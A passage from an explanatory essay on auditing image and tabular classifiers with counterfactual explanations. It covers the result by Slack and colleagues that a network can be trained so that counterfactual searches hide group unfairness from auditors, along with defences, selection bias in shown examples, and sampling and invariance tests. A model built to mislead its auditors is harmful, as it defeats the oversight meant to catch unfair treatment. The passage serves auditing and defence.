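| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| The same, favouring few changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Guided by typical examples | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
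| DiCE, which returns several counterfactuals | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

An auditor who used the first method would see almost equal treatment, even though members of the favoured group who knew the trick needed to change their inputs only a twentieth as much. The manipulated network was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an unmanipulated one. Its counterfactuals were only slightly less realistic, so looking for odd results would not have helped much in detecting the manipulation.

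Every one of these counterfactuals did change the model's answer, but the auditor wrongly assumed that the search had found the closest one. People often make the same assumption about images, and image classifiers have far more input values in which a closer counterfactual could be hidden. Slack and colleagues had more success with 99 features than with seven, but their training method needs much more computation when there are many features, and they did not try it on images. An attacker would also need a different approach for methods that search through a generator. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that an image shows the smallest possible change, but it does not demonstrate an attack on image counterfactuals.

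Adding random noise to the search's starting point was the most effective defence tested. With the first method, it reduced the favoured group's advantage to a factor of 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Restricting the search to fewer features also helped, as did using a smaller model, though a model with a quarter of the parameters was only 72% accurate.

### One starting point and one of many changes

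A model's counterfactuals can vary from one input to the next even if nobody has tampered with the model. For example, adding hair may push the answer towards "benign" for one photograph of a skin lesion and towards "malignant" for another. A single altered image can't show which effect is more common, or whether hair affects the answer at all for most photographs.

Many different changes can also flip the answer for the same photograph. In the three-pixel example, any one of three changes is enough: darkening the first pixel by slightly more than 0.15, brightening the second by slightly more than 0.10, or darkening the third by slightly more than 0.30. Someone who saw only one of these counterfactuals could form a theory of the classifier that the other two would contradict. A real photograph has many thousands of pixels, and the norm, the starting point and the generator all influence which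 counterfactual the search returns.

The person who publishes the images also chooses which ones to show. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the program changed how people read 37 of 100 digits at the larger L∞ budget. A figure showing only six of those 37 would have suggested that the method almost always works. Tramèr and colleagues showed failures beside the successes and reported the rate. When a paper shows only its clearest zebra or most convincing smile, few readers can correct for the selection, because they can't see the rejected images.

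Informal inspection can mislead the researchers too. Feather and colleagues looked at or listened to examples before each experiment and could spot the largest effects, but they could not reliably predict the outcome because natural images and sounds vary so much. For the main vision and hearing experiments, they made metamers from 400 photographs and 400 speech clips and measured how often people recognised them.

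### How far more examples help

These faults come largely from small samples and careless presentation. An auditor can choose the photographs at random, run several searches from different starting points on each, and count how often a feature changes. If a fault affects 5% of photographs and the search reveals it whenever it is present, an auditor who checks ten random photographs will miss it about 60% of the time. Checking sixty reduces that to about 5%.

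That assumption fails for invariance. Counterfactuals show only changes to which the model responds, so even a thousand of them will not include the pineapple that it failed to detect. To find such failures, somebody has to make a change that ought to matter and check whether the answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues did this when they turned one digit into another, and an auditor of a skin-cancer classifier could do it by replacing a harmless mole with a melanoma while keeping the surrounding skin unchanged.

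Direct tests also reduce the risk of being misled by a hidden route or a visualisation. If a counterfactual suggests that a classifier relies on sand, the auditor can compare its outputs on real photographs of crabs with and without sand. A network like the one Geirhos and colleagues built would process those photographs as natural input, so its outputs would reflect its ordinary behaviour. The auditor still has to think of the test, and may not think to test a feature that never appears in the altered images.
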